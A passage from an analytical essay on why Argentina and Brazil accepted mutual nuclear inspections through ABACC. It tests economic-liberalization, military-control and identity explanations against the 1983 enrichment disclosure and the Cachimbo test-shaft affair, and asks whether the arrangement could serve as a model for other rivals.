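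Foreign incentives shape each coalition's nuclear policy. From the 1970s, a country that refused full-scope safeguards risked losing access to technology, loans, investment and export markets. A company with no interest in nuclear policy might start to care about it if it prevented the company from importing advanced computers. Liberalizers could expect debt relief, aid and investors' confidence in return for restraint. Foreign disapproval hurt their opponents less and could even help them, because defying it let them display self-reliance.

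The domestic reasons are just as important to the theory. A large, secretive nuclear programme enlarges the state, feeds inflation and supports officials and contractors who oppose reform. Liberalizers therefore want to cut it anyway. In Solingen's words, they "do not merely trade away the right to have 'the bomb'" for money. Inward-looking governments want to keep the programme because its jobs and contracts go to their supporters.

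Solingen calls the relationship probabilistic and expects it to be clearer when liberalizers are strong. Weak liberalizers are easily accused of selling out to foreigners, and they depend on partners who may want to keep the nuclear programme.

The theory depends on each coalition's stake in the wider world economy, so the low level of trade between Brazil and Argentina does not count against it.

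### The record, government by government

Solingen applies the theory to both countries from the 1950s on. Her classifications, with later evidence added, look like this:

| Government | Coalition | Expected nuclear policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perón, Argentina (1946–55) | Nationalist | Independence | Started a well-funded programme and falsely announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion |
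| Vargas, Brazil (1951–54) | Nationalist | Independence | Demanded nuclear technology in return for uranium and thorium |
| Videla, Argentina (1976–81) | Liberalizing but weak | Restraint, if he could impose it | Signed the 1980 accord but did not cut back the navy's programme |
| Alfonsín, Argentina (1983–89) | Mixed | Slow progress | Offered Brazil bilateral inspections |
| Sarney, Brazil (1985–90) | Nationalist and populist at first, more orthodox later | Slow progress at best | Signed declarations but accepted no inspections |
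| Menem, Argentina (1989–99) | Strongly liberalizing | Renunciation | Accepted inspections and joined the NPT |
| Collor, Brazil (1990–92) | Liberalizing | Renunciation | Closed the Cachimbo shaft and accepted inspections |
| Franco, Brazil (1992–94) | Nationalist | Retreat | The lower house approved the inspection agreements |

The economic liberalization theory fits events in Brazil in 1954 well. That year Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who ran Brazil's research council, tried to buy three uranium-enrichment centrifuges from West Germany. Café Filho, who succeeded Vargas and wanted foreign investment, dismissed Álvaro Alberto and gave the United States a two-year monopoly on uranium research and extraction. Under Kubitschek, whom the old Vargas coalition supported, a parliamentary commission again called for an independent programme. Economic and nuclear policy changed together twice within a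 few years, although a president who wanted American goodwill for other reasons might have acted as Café Filho did.

Videla's government fits the economic liberalization explanation less easily. His economy minister, Martínez de Hoz, attacked the bloated state sector, and the nuclear programme was an obvious target, but the navy protected it. Solingen's earlier article *Macropolitical consensus and lateral autonomy in industrial policy* (1993) helps explain how. Argentina's governments never agreed for long on an industrial strategy, and CNEA had enough autonomy to pursue its own. Even the foreign ministry had little influence over CNEA.

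This explanation is convincing, but it depends on who controlled the programme, which is Sotomayor Velázquez's subject. Solingen also describes the navy as friendlier to private business and the army as more attached to the state. Yet the navy still defended an expensive state programme that it ran.

Alfonsín's nuclear policy is harder to explain by economic liberalization. Writing in 1994, Solingen saw moderate progress under him but "no real breakthrough", as one would expect of a government that only partly liberalized. Archives opened since then show that he offered Brazil much of what Menem later signed. Brazil was mostly responsible for the lack of a breakthrough, and Argentina wanted bilateral inspections before it had a strongly liberalizing president.

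Solingen's theory explains the steps Menem added better than democracy does. By October 1990 his government had sold state monopolies in five sectors, according to Schenoni. It put the nuclear programme under a planning official who wanted to privatise nuclear activities. It also joined international controls on missiles and, in 1995, the NPT, which Alfonsín had been trying to avoid. Spektor reports that finance ministries and some companies in both countries had come to think that the nuclear programmes discouraged foreign investors. Solingen describes a similar mechanism, but Spektor cites no document showing that this concern was the deciding factor in accepting inspections.

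### Brazil's inspections and its tariffs

In Brazil, the economic opening had barely begun when Collor accepted inspections. Schenoni puts Brazil's average import tariff in mid-1990 at 25.4 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent in Argentina. Sarney's trade reforms of 1988–90 had mostly removed redundant tariffs and special import arrangements, and had little effect on protection.

Sotomayor Velázquez's broader objection is that nuclear cooperation came before liberalization and that ABACC, which he dates to 1990, led to Mercosur, the South American trade bloc founded in 1991. The dates do not support this, because the nuclear and economic negotiations went on at the same time. Menem and Collor agreed to create a common market in July 1990, four months before they agreed to inspections, and they signed Mercosur's founding treaty in March 1991, four months before the treaty that created ABACC.

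Schenoni, whose theory concerns the weaker country's domestic coalition, also tests the rival explanations of the 1990–94 agreements. All the proposed causes, including democracy, were present, but he finds that only the change of coalition came immediately before the important steps. His most striking evidence is that Menem sent Congress the law fixing the peso to the dollar, which hurt Argentine industry, at almost the same time as he signed the Mercosur treaty. This helps to explain Mercosur, but it explains much less about inspections, which Menem had accepted four months earlier, and does not explain why Brazil accepted them.

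Solingen has a fair answer to the tariff figures, because her theory is about what a governing coalition wants. Collor had been in office for only a few months but had committed himself to opening the economy, and a government that hopes to attract investors has reason to reassure them before its reforms take effect.

But if, as this answer implies, weak liberalizers cannot curb nuclear programmes, Collor should have struggled to do so. Brazilian industrialists and state officials were still powerful, and by Schenoni's account they joined the established parties in calling for his impeachment when he pressed on with reform. He was out of office by the end of 1992. In 1990 he had been popular enough to overrule the officers, but Solingen's theory requires organised economic support rather than personal popularity.

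Itamar Franco, who replaced Collor, stopped the liberalization, courted nationalists and military officers, and endorsed statements about Brazil's nuclear sovereignty. Yet in late 1993 the lower house approved the inspection agreements, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. Solingen treats Brazil's continued refusal to join the NPT as a side-payment, a concession that kept the nationalists quiet while the agreements went through. The economic ministry's pressure supports her view that economic liberalizers favour nuclear restraint. Brazil's later accession to the NPT also supports it, since Brazil joined in 1998, four years after she wrote, under Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who had resumed moderate reforms.

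### Whether anything could refute the theory

Each of Solingen's replies is plausible, but together they make her theory fit almost any outcome. If a liberalizer keeps the nuclear programme, she can reply that his coalition was weak; if a nationalist accepts inspections, that he compensated his supporters in some other way; and if inspections come before the economy opens, that the commitment to open it was enough. She leaves "thresholds, lags, and sequences" to later research.

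The theory can still be tested if researchers measure a coalition's strength without looking at nuclear policy, for example by its budget cuts, privatisations and votes in Congress. Menem would score high, while Collor's score would depend heavily on the month in which it was measured.

Solingen's wider test compares the Korean peninsula, South Asia, the Middle East, and Argentina and Brazil over about three decades. She finds that no country that had considered a nuclear option endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition. Evidence could disprove this bold claim, but she classified both the coalitions and the policies herself, already knowing the outcomes. Her later book *Nuclear Logics* (2007) extends the argument with cases from East Asia and the Middle East.

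Statistical work gives less support to domestic explanations. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, quoted by Sotomayor Velázquez, concluded in 2007 that claims about domestic politics "are much exaggerated". They found that democracies with weapons programmes were slightly more likely to build weapons. Sotomayor Velázquez objects that they distinguished only democracies from non-democracies. Their result counts against a simple democratic explanation, but they did not test the effects of coalitions or civilian control, and building a bomb is a different outcome from accepting inspectors.

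Sotomayor Velázquez compares Argentina and Brazil with Mexico. For decades Mexico protected its industry and had a strongly nationalist government, yet it led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco in the 1960s. Unlike the armies of Argentina and Brazil, Mexico's had accepted civilian rule since a pact of 1929. He argues that Mexico's leaders answered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with diplomacy partly because a military response would have brought the generals back into politics. But Mexico never considered building a bomb, so it falls outside Solingen's theory, and as a neighbour of the United States it may have had other reasons to feel safe without one.

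Brazil provides a better test. In 1963 President João Goulart, whom Solingen classifies as a nationalist, joined four other Latin American governments in a declaration calling for negotiations on a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons. The generals who overthrew him in 1964 were friendlier to foreign investment but backed away from the idea. Solingen's theory predicts the opposite, and Sotomayor Velázquez's emphasis on military power fits the change better. Solingen could reply that Goulart had promised only to negotiate, and that her claim concerns effective commitments.

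## Whether either country feared the other's bomb, and what that means for the case as a precedent

Menem and Collor would have had economic and domestic reasons to accept inspections even if neither had worried about the other country's nuclear plans. Whether the two countries did worry matters most to people who want to apply the case elsewhere. If Argentina and Brazil feared each other's bomb, then ABACC, their joint inspection agency, shows that rivals can agree to inspections despite such fear. If they did not, it shows only that rivals can agree to inspections without that fear, which is easier. Twice in the 1980s, one country learned something alarming about the other, and its reaction is the best evidence of whether they were afraid.

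### Argentina's announcement in 1983

In November 1983, before making the news public, General Reynaldo Bignone, Argentina's last military president, wrote to Brazil's President Figueiredo that Argentina had learned to enrich uranium and would use it for peaceful ends. Figueiredo replied that he was pleased at Argentina's success. The letter soon reached the newspaper Folha de São Paulo, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon.

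Brazilian officials' private actions are better evidence than a polite reply, which worried governments also send. Castro Neves, who was then on the staff of the National Security Council, said in the Wilson Center's oral history that "there was surprise". A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires then studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu. Gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method used there, needs a lot of power to run its compressors, and the diplomat concluded that the plant did not have enough to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

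On 3 December, a week before Alfonsín took office, Brazil's foreign minister, Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro, met Caputo and proposed a joint declaration that neither country intended to make nuclear explosives. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* suggests that the news from Pilcaniyeu may have prompted the offer. Guerreiro said he wanted to dispel any idea in Latin America, the United States and Europe that the two countries were rivals, and to stop outsiders from setting them against each other.

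Brazil let the proposed declaration drop, although Alfonsín accepted it. Figueiredo liked the idea and sent it to the agencies involved in the nuclear programme. They had doubts about the timing and about how others might later interpret the text, and the two governments never issued it. The proposal could be read as a frightened government's attempt to restrain a neighbour that had pulled ahead, but officials who feared an Argentine bomb would probably have accepted the promise while it was on offer.

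Brazil's nuclear establishment responded by working harder on its own enrichment. The Wilson Center's editors call this competitive emulation and find no evidence that officials saw a military threat. But they also report that in October 1985 Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Doyle cites a press report from September 1985 that Brazil's army minister favoured building a bomb. Mallea and Spektor, who wrote the oral history's introduction, argue that officers talked up the Argentine threat mainly to justify a Brazilian weapon and to weaken Sarney. That may well explain what the officers said, but it does not explain the flights, which nobody publicised and which suggest that someone in the armed forces wanted to know what the Argentines were doing.

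### The shaft at Cachimbo

In August 1986 the newspaper Folha reported that the Brazilian Air Force had drilled shafts at Cachimbo for nuclear tests. Brazil quickly told Argentina in an unsigned diplomatic note that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste, like the repositories Argentina had built in Patagonia. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, recalled that relations were very good at the time and that "we did not ask for more".

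Sarney later admitted that the explanation was false. According to MercoPress (2005), he said that the drilling had surprised him and that he had ordered the head of the Security Council to seal the site and announce the waste story. If he did give that order, there was still something left for Collor to close in 1990. Sarney worried that publicity would damage the new friendship with Argentina. The Week's *Forgotten nuclear dreams* reports him as saying that he had denied the programme's existence to avoid starting an arms race.

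This is the most direct testimony that a president of either country expected the other to be alarmed. But Sarney gave it nineteen years later, and it is a flattering reason for having misled the public. If he did expect alarm in Buenos Aires, he misjudged the Argentines. Spektor writes that Argentina already knew about the site, though Brazil had never officially told it. Ornstein, of Argentina's CNEA, remembered "some bewilderment" but no sign that a test was coming. To him it looked like a local initiative by one of the armed services, which was close to the truth. The Argentines were more surprised that Brazil had let such a secret leak, or that someone had leaked it on purpose. Alfonsín's government decided that a public fuss would do more harm than good.

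Spektor calls the Argentine policy "strategic patience". Officials in Buenos Aires knew that Brazil's nuclear work was small and split between rival services, and that Sarney had to move carefully. So they kept asking for more openness and accepted slow answers.

Not all the testimony agrees. At a 1996 meeting in Israel of Argentine and Brazilian policymakers and foreign experts, no one objected to the statement that Cachimbo had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. That meeting was sixteen years closer to the events than the oral history. But Argentina's conduct makes it hard to believe that its government expected a Brazilian bomb. Carasales notes that Alfonsín's party disliked nuclear power and cut CNEA's funds substantially, which slowed some parts of the programme and stopped others.

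### The case for real fear

João Resende-Santos, who attributes the 1980 accord partly to Argentina's decline, thinks the danger was real. Spektor quotes him as writing that each country wanted nuclear technology as "an insurance policy against the other's nuclear ambitions". Resende-Santos says that by 1976 strategists on both sides had concluded that the two rivals were nuclear-capable. Charles Kupchan reads the case similarly in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010). He argues that a weakened Argentina needed an agreement with a stronger Brazil, which might otherwise have pressed ahead without any commitments.

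The Wilson Center volume gives this view some support. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, later Brazil's foreign minister, recalled that the Brazilian military saw war with Argentina as its most likely conflict and trained for it under the Beta Plan. Intelligence services in both countries reported that a nuclear spiral was possible. By 1984, Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy, which implies that they had taught it before.

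But an army can plan for a war with its neighbour without expecting the neighbour to build a bomb. Both countries began their secret enrichment projects at least two years after 1976, so strategists who called them nuclear-capable that year were describing a capability they thought the countries might develop. "Insurance" against Brazil also does not match Ornstein's account of Pilcaniyeu as a response to Carter.

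American intelligence took the risk seriously. The CIA's *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falklands Defeat* (1982), an estimate prepared with several other agencies, judged that Argentina would be technically able to make nuclear explosives before 1990. Its most likely route was to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel at the plant it was building at Ezeiza, which could yield enough for a device in 1987. The analysts thought that losing the Falklands war had probably made Argentina want a weapons option more but left it less able to pay for one. They added that an open test "could easily lead to a nuclear arms race with Brazil". Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) quotes a stronger passage warning that an Argentine device could push Brazil to seek a weapon as quickly as possible.

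These forecasts describe how Brazil would react to an Argentine nuclear test, which never took place. They do not show whether Brazilians were afraid in 1982, and the same document lists Brazil's likely reaction as a reason for Argentina not to test. Two years later, according to the Wilson Center, American intelligence concluded that Argentina had no programme to develop or test nuclear explosives.

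The estimate does point to a more dangerous course the two countries did not take. After the defeat, some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help secure the islands. A bomb built for that purpose would have been directed at Britain, but it would also have given Brazil a nuclear-armed neighbour. The oral history's organisers asked how Brazil would have responded and could not find an answer.

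### The case against, and how good the witnesses are

Spektor summarises the opposing view, held by John Redick, Mitchell Reiss, Paulo Wrobel and James Doyle. They accept that the two militaries distrusted each other and even made plans for war, but argue that neither country faced an imminent threat from the other and that a shared dislike of the non-proliferation rules was stronger than any mutual fear. Doyle wrote in his workshop report that the two countries' security concerns about each other "were never overriding". Carasales wrote that the two countries were rivals but not enemies.

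The 2012 oral history firmly supports this view and concludes that the relationship was not a security dilemma. Much now depends on that conclusion, so how it was reached matters.

The organisers, from the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, the University of Birmingham and the Wilson Center, spent months in the archives and assembled a briefing book of about 200 pages. They interviewed every former official they could find who was willing to talk, then invited nine to a three-day meeting, which seven attended. They wanted people who would disagree with one another, and they avoided grand figures to whom the others might defer. Spektor moderated, while researchers sent him follow-up questions electronically. He asked what people had known at the time and what they would have done if events had gone differently. When someone's memory was vague, he could show them a cable from the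 period.

This method is better than interviewing witnesses one at a time, but the editors acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the witnesses tended to describe cooperation as smoother than the documents show. They had a motive to do so, because both countries still cite their successful cooperation to resist demands for more intrusive inspections. A former diplomat who says "we were never afraid" is therefore repeating something close to official policy.

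The choice of witnesses is also a problem. Six of the seven were diplomats, and the seventh, Ornstein, was a retired Argentine naval officer. None came from the Brazilian armed forces, whose officers had run the parallel programme and dug the shaft. The archives the team lists are those of the two foreign ministries and the United States, along with private papers, and Spektor says that documents on the Brazilian programme are scarce. Any Brazilian fear of Argentina would probably be recorded in the files of the three armed services, which historians have hardly seen.

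The evidence that Argentina did not fear a Brazilian bomb seems fairly strong, because witnesses' accounts, budgets and behaviour all support it. The evidence that Brazil's presidents and diplomats did not fear an Argentine bomb is nearly as strong. It is still unclear what Brazilian officers thought, but the bomb's advocates failed to win over their own colleagues, which suggests that few officers found the Argentine threat convincing.

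### Trust or shared identity

Some scholars explain the calm by how the two countries saw each other. Their accounts are called constructivist because they treat enmity and friendship as things people make rather than as results of the balance of power. These scholars disagree about when the good relationship began.

Nicholas Wheeler, the British scholar behind the oral history, stresses trust between individual leaders, built through risky gestures. When Alfonsín landed in Brazil in November 1985 to meet Sarney for the first time, he asked to see the Itaipu dam. Saracho said the visit meant the old quarrel was over. In July 1987 Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu with his technicians. That September, before Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín in person. Alfonsín visited Iperó in April 1988, against the advice of Rex Nazareth,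 the head of Brazil's CNEN, who feared the visit would lead to demands for still more openness, as it did.

Sarney's staff called this "photo diplomacy", according to Fleck's *Amizade de Sarney e Alfonsín freou corrida nuclear no Cone Sul*, because pictures of the two presidents inside the plants showed that neither had anything left to hide. In Correio Braziliense's *MERCOSUR garante de paz* (2025), Sarney still gives the two visits the main credit for ending the nuclear race. Visitors on a tour can judge how big and how advanced a plant is, but unlike inspectors, they cannot tell whether any uranium is missing.

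Jacques Hymans explains the case mainly through identity. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that leaders want the bomb when they both fear an outside enemy and take great pride in what their nation can do. Leaders with the pride but not the fear want their own advanced technology but stop short of a weapon, and he puts Argentina's leaders in this group. Oelsner, Fabbri and Januário also emphasise identity, including an ideal of technological autonomy that the two countries shared. Someone who holds that ideal can see a neighbour's secret enrichment plant as a fellow developing country standing up to the nuclear powers. Argentine officials told the oral history's interviewers much the same about Brazil's programme.

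Hymans therefore calls the nuclear agreements "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust. The Wilson Center's editors partly agree, but object that leaders chose to trust each other and could have done otherwise.

The two disclosures help to decide between these views. Sarney and Alfonsín faced only the Cachimbo crisis together, although the Wilson Center's summary of the oral history also lists Itaipu and the enrichment announcement. Generals settled the Itaipu dispute in 1979, and Bignone and Figueiredo were in power when Brazil reacted mildly to the news of enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, sixteen months before Sarney took office. Trust between Sarney and Alfonsín therefore cannot explain that reaction. It might explain Argentina's restraint over Cachimbo, since the two presidents had met by then, but neither had yet seen the other's enrichment plant.

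The identity explanation accounts for the early calm better, as does the Pilcaniyeu plant's shortage of electricity. Identity explains less well why Brazil refused inspections for five years, because a shared ideal of autonomy, if anything, gives both countries a reason to keep all inspectors out.

If there was little fear, something else must have stood in the way of trust, and Sarney's account suggests it was pride. He told Fleck, in *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, that the tour of Pilcaniyeu showed the Argentines to be ten years ahead, and that Brazil had put off inspections to avoid admitting how far behind it was. He denied that he had been protecting the military. One should not take the denial at face value, but Ricupero's recollection supports the part about pride. After Brazil's own announcement, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game",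 and it became easier to persuade the nuclear establishment to stop competing.

The tour revealed that Argentina's lead was bigger than anyone had expected. This should have terrified Sarney if Brazil feared an Argentine weapon, but he seems to have been embarrassed instead. The visits helped to overcome wounded pride, habits of secrecy and officials who wanted to be left alone. Removing these obstacles took some political courage, but they are not evidence that either country believed the other might soon be able to destroy it.

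### Mistrust after ABACC

Pereira (2017), in a dissertation, concludes that civilian leaders ended the remaining mistrust between 1988 and 1991 by creating institutions for nuclear cooperation. But Spektor thinks the arrangements have managed suspicion without removing it, and that competition over nuclear technology could return.

Brazil's later conduct provides some evidence for his view. Soon after joining the NPT in 1998, it quietly revived plans to enrich uranium on an industrial scale and discussions of a nuclear-powered submarine. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had attacked the NPT before a military audience during his 2002 campaign, pursued both projects. An industrial enrichment plant opened at Resende in 2004, and Brazil refused to let international inspectors see the centrifuges, citing the risk of industrial espionage. That year Lula's science minister lost his job after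 saying that Brazil should learn how to build nuclear devices. His vice-president remained in office after later praising the deterrent value of a nuclear weapon.

The submarine is the hardest of these to fit into an inspection system. The four-party agreement of 1991 allows special procedures for nuclear material used in propulsion, so fuel could spend long periods at sea where inspectors cannot reach it.

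A leaked American cable of December 2009, which Spektor quotes, records how Argentine officials said they would respond in the "unlikely event" that Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capacity. They would build some advanced but peaceful piece of nuclear technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, to show that they could. The officials did not fully trust Brazil, contrary to Pereira's conclusion, but even in the worst case they planned to respond by demonstrating their technical ability. *The Ambiguities of Brazil in the Nuclear Area* (2020) applies the old phrase "strategic patience" to Argentina's policy in these years as well.

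### Whether other rivals could copy it

People have suggested the Argentine-Brazilian arrangement as a model for the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, the Middle East, and even Russia and Ukraine. Carasales, who lists these suggestions, advises caution. Argentina and Brazil had not fought since the 1820s and had settled a bitter border dispute by arbitration. They also improved their whole relationship at once, including trade. He thinks trying to build confidence in nuclear matters alone will probably fail while everything else points to conflict. Most participants in Doyle's workshop doubted that the lessons would transfer, and the group broadly agreed that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger motives for wanting the bomb than Argentina and Brazil did.

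Sceptics argue that ABACC worked because so little was at stake. Defenders of the precedent reply that this judgement relies on hindsight. Spektor told Fleck that the two presidents made a "risky bet" by confronting their own militaries and opening their programmes without being sure what the other was doing. The Wilson Center's editors likewise think events could have gone worse at several points.

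They are right about the uncertainty. Brazil's Air Force had dug a shaft for a nuclear test, and Argentina accepted a false story about it. But agreements are hard to reach because of the danger the parties perceive at the time, not the danger a historian can see afterwards, and Argentine officials perceived very little. The editors wonder whether the calm would have survived if either enrichment plant had been industrial in scale. The two governments began talking while their plants were still too small to frighten anyone, and the better lesson from the near misses is that rivals at a similarly early stage could do the same.

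A more promising reply is that ABACC's techniques may work elsewhere even if its politics cannot be reproduced. *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from the German research consortium VeSPoTec, makes this distinction and notes that some experts hesitate to recommend the institution itself. Carasales describes a sequence that other countries could follow. They first open their plants to each other's visits and exchange technicians. They add formal controls later, since visits alone will not reassure anyone for long. A joint body then carries out the inspections, which is easier to accept than inspectors sent by a former rival.

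Under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Argentina and Brazil also began their common system by exchanging lists, and they moved on to inspections within two years. Despite their hostility, India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists through several military crises, but the exchange has not led to inspections.

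Korea is an even closer comparison. In a declaration that took effect in February 1992, North and South Korea renounced nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing, and agreed to inspect each other through a joint commission. On paper, this went further than Argentina and Brazil had gone. The commission never agreed on how to inspect and carried out no inspections.

ABACC's method also makes sense only if neither country has a bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does, so a regional agency that included any of them would first have to deal with disarmament or leave the weapons outside its scope. Carasales concedes that even if two neighbours trust each other, outsiders could suspect their agency of superficial checks, or of hiding collusion against a third country, and this is why Argentina and Brazil had to bring in the IAEA.
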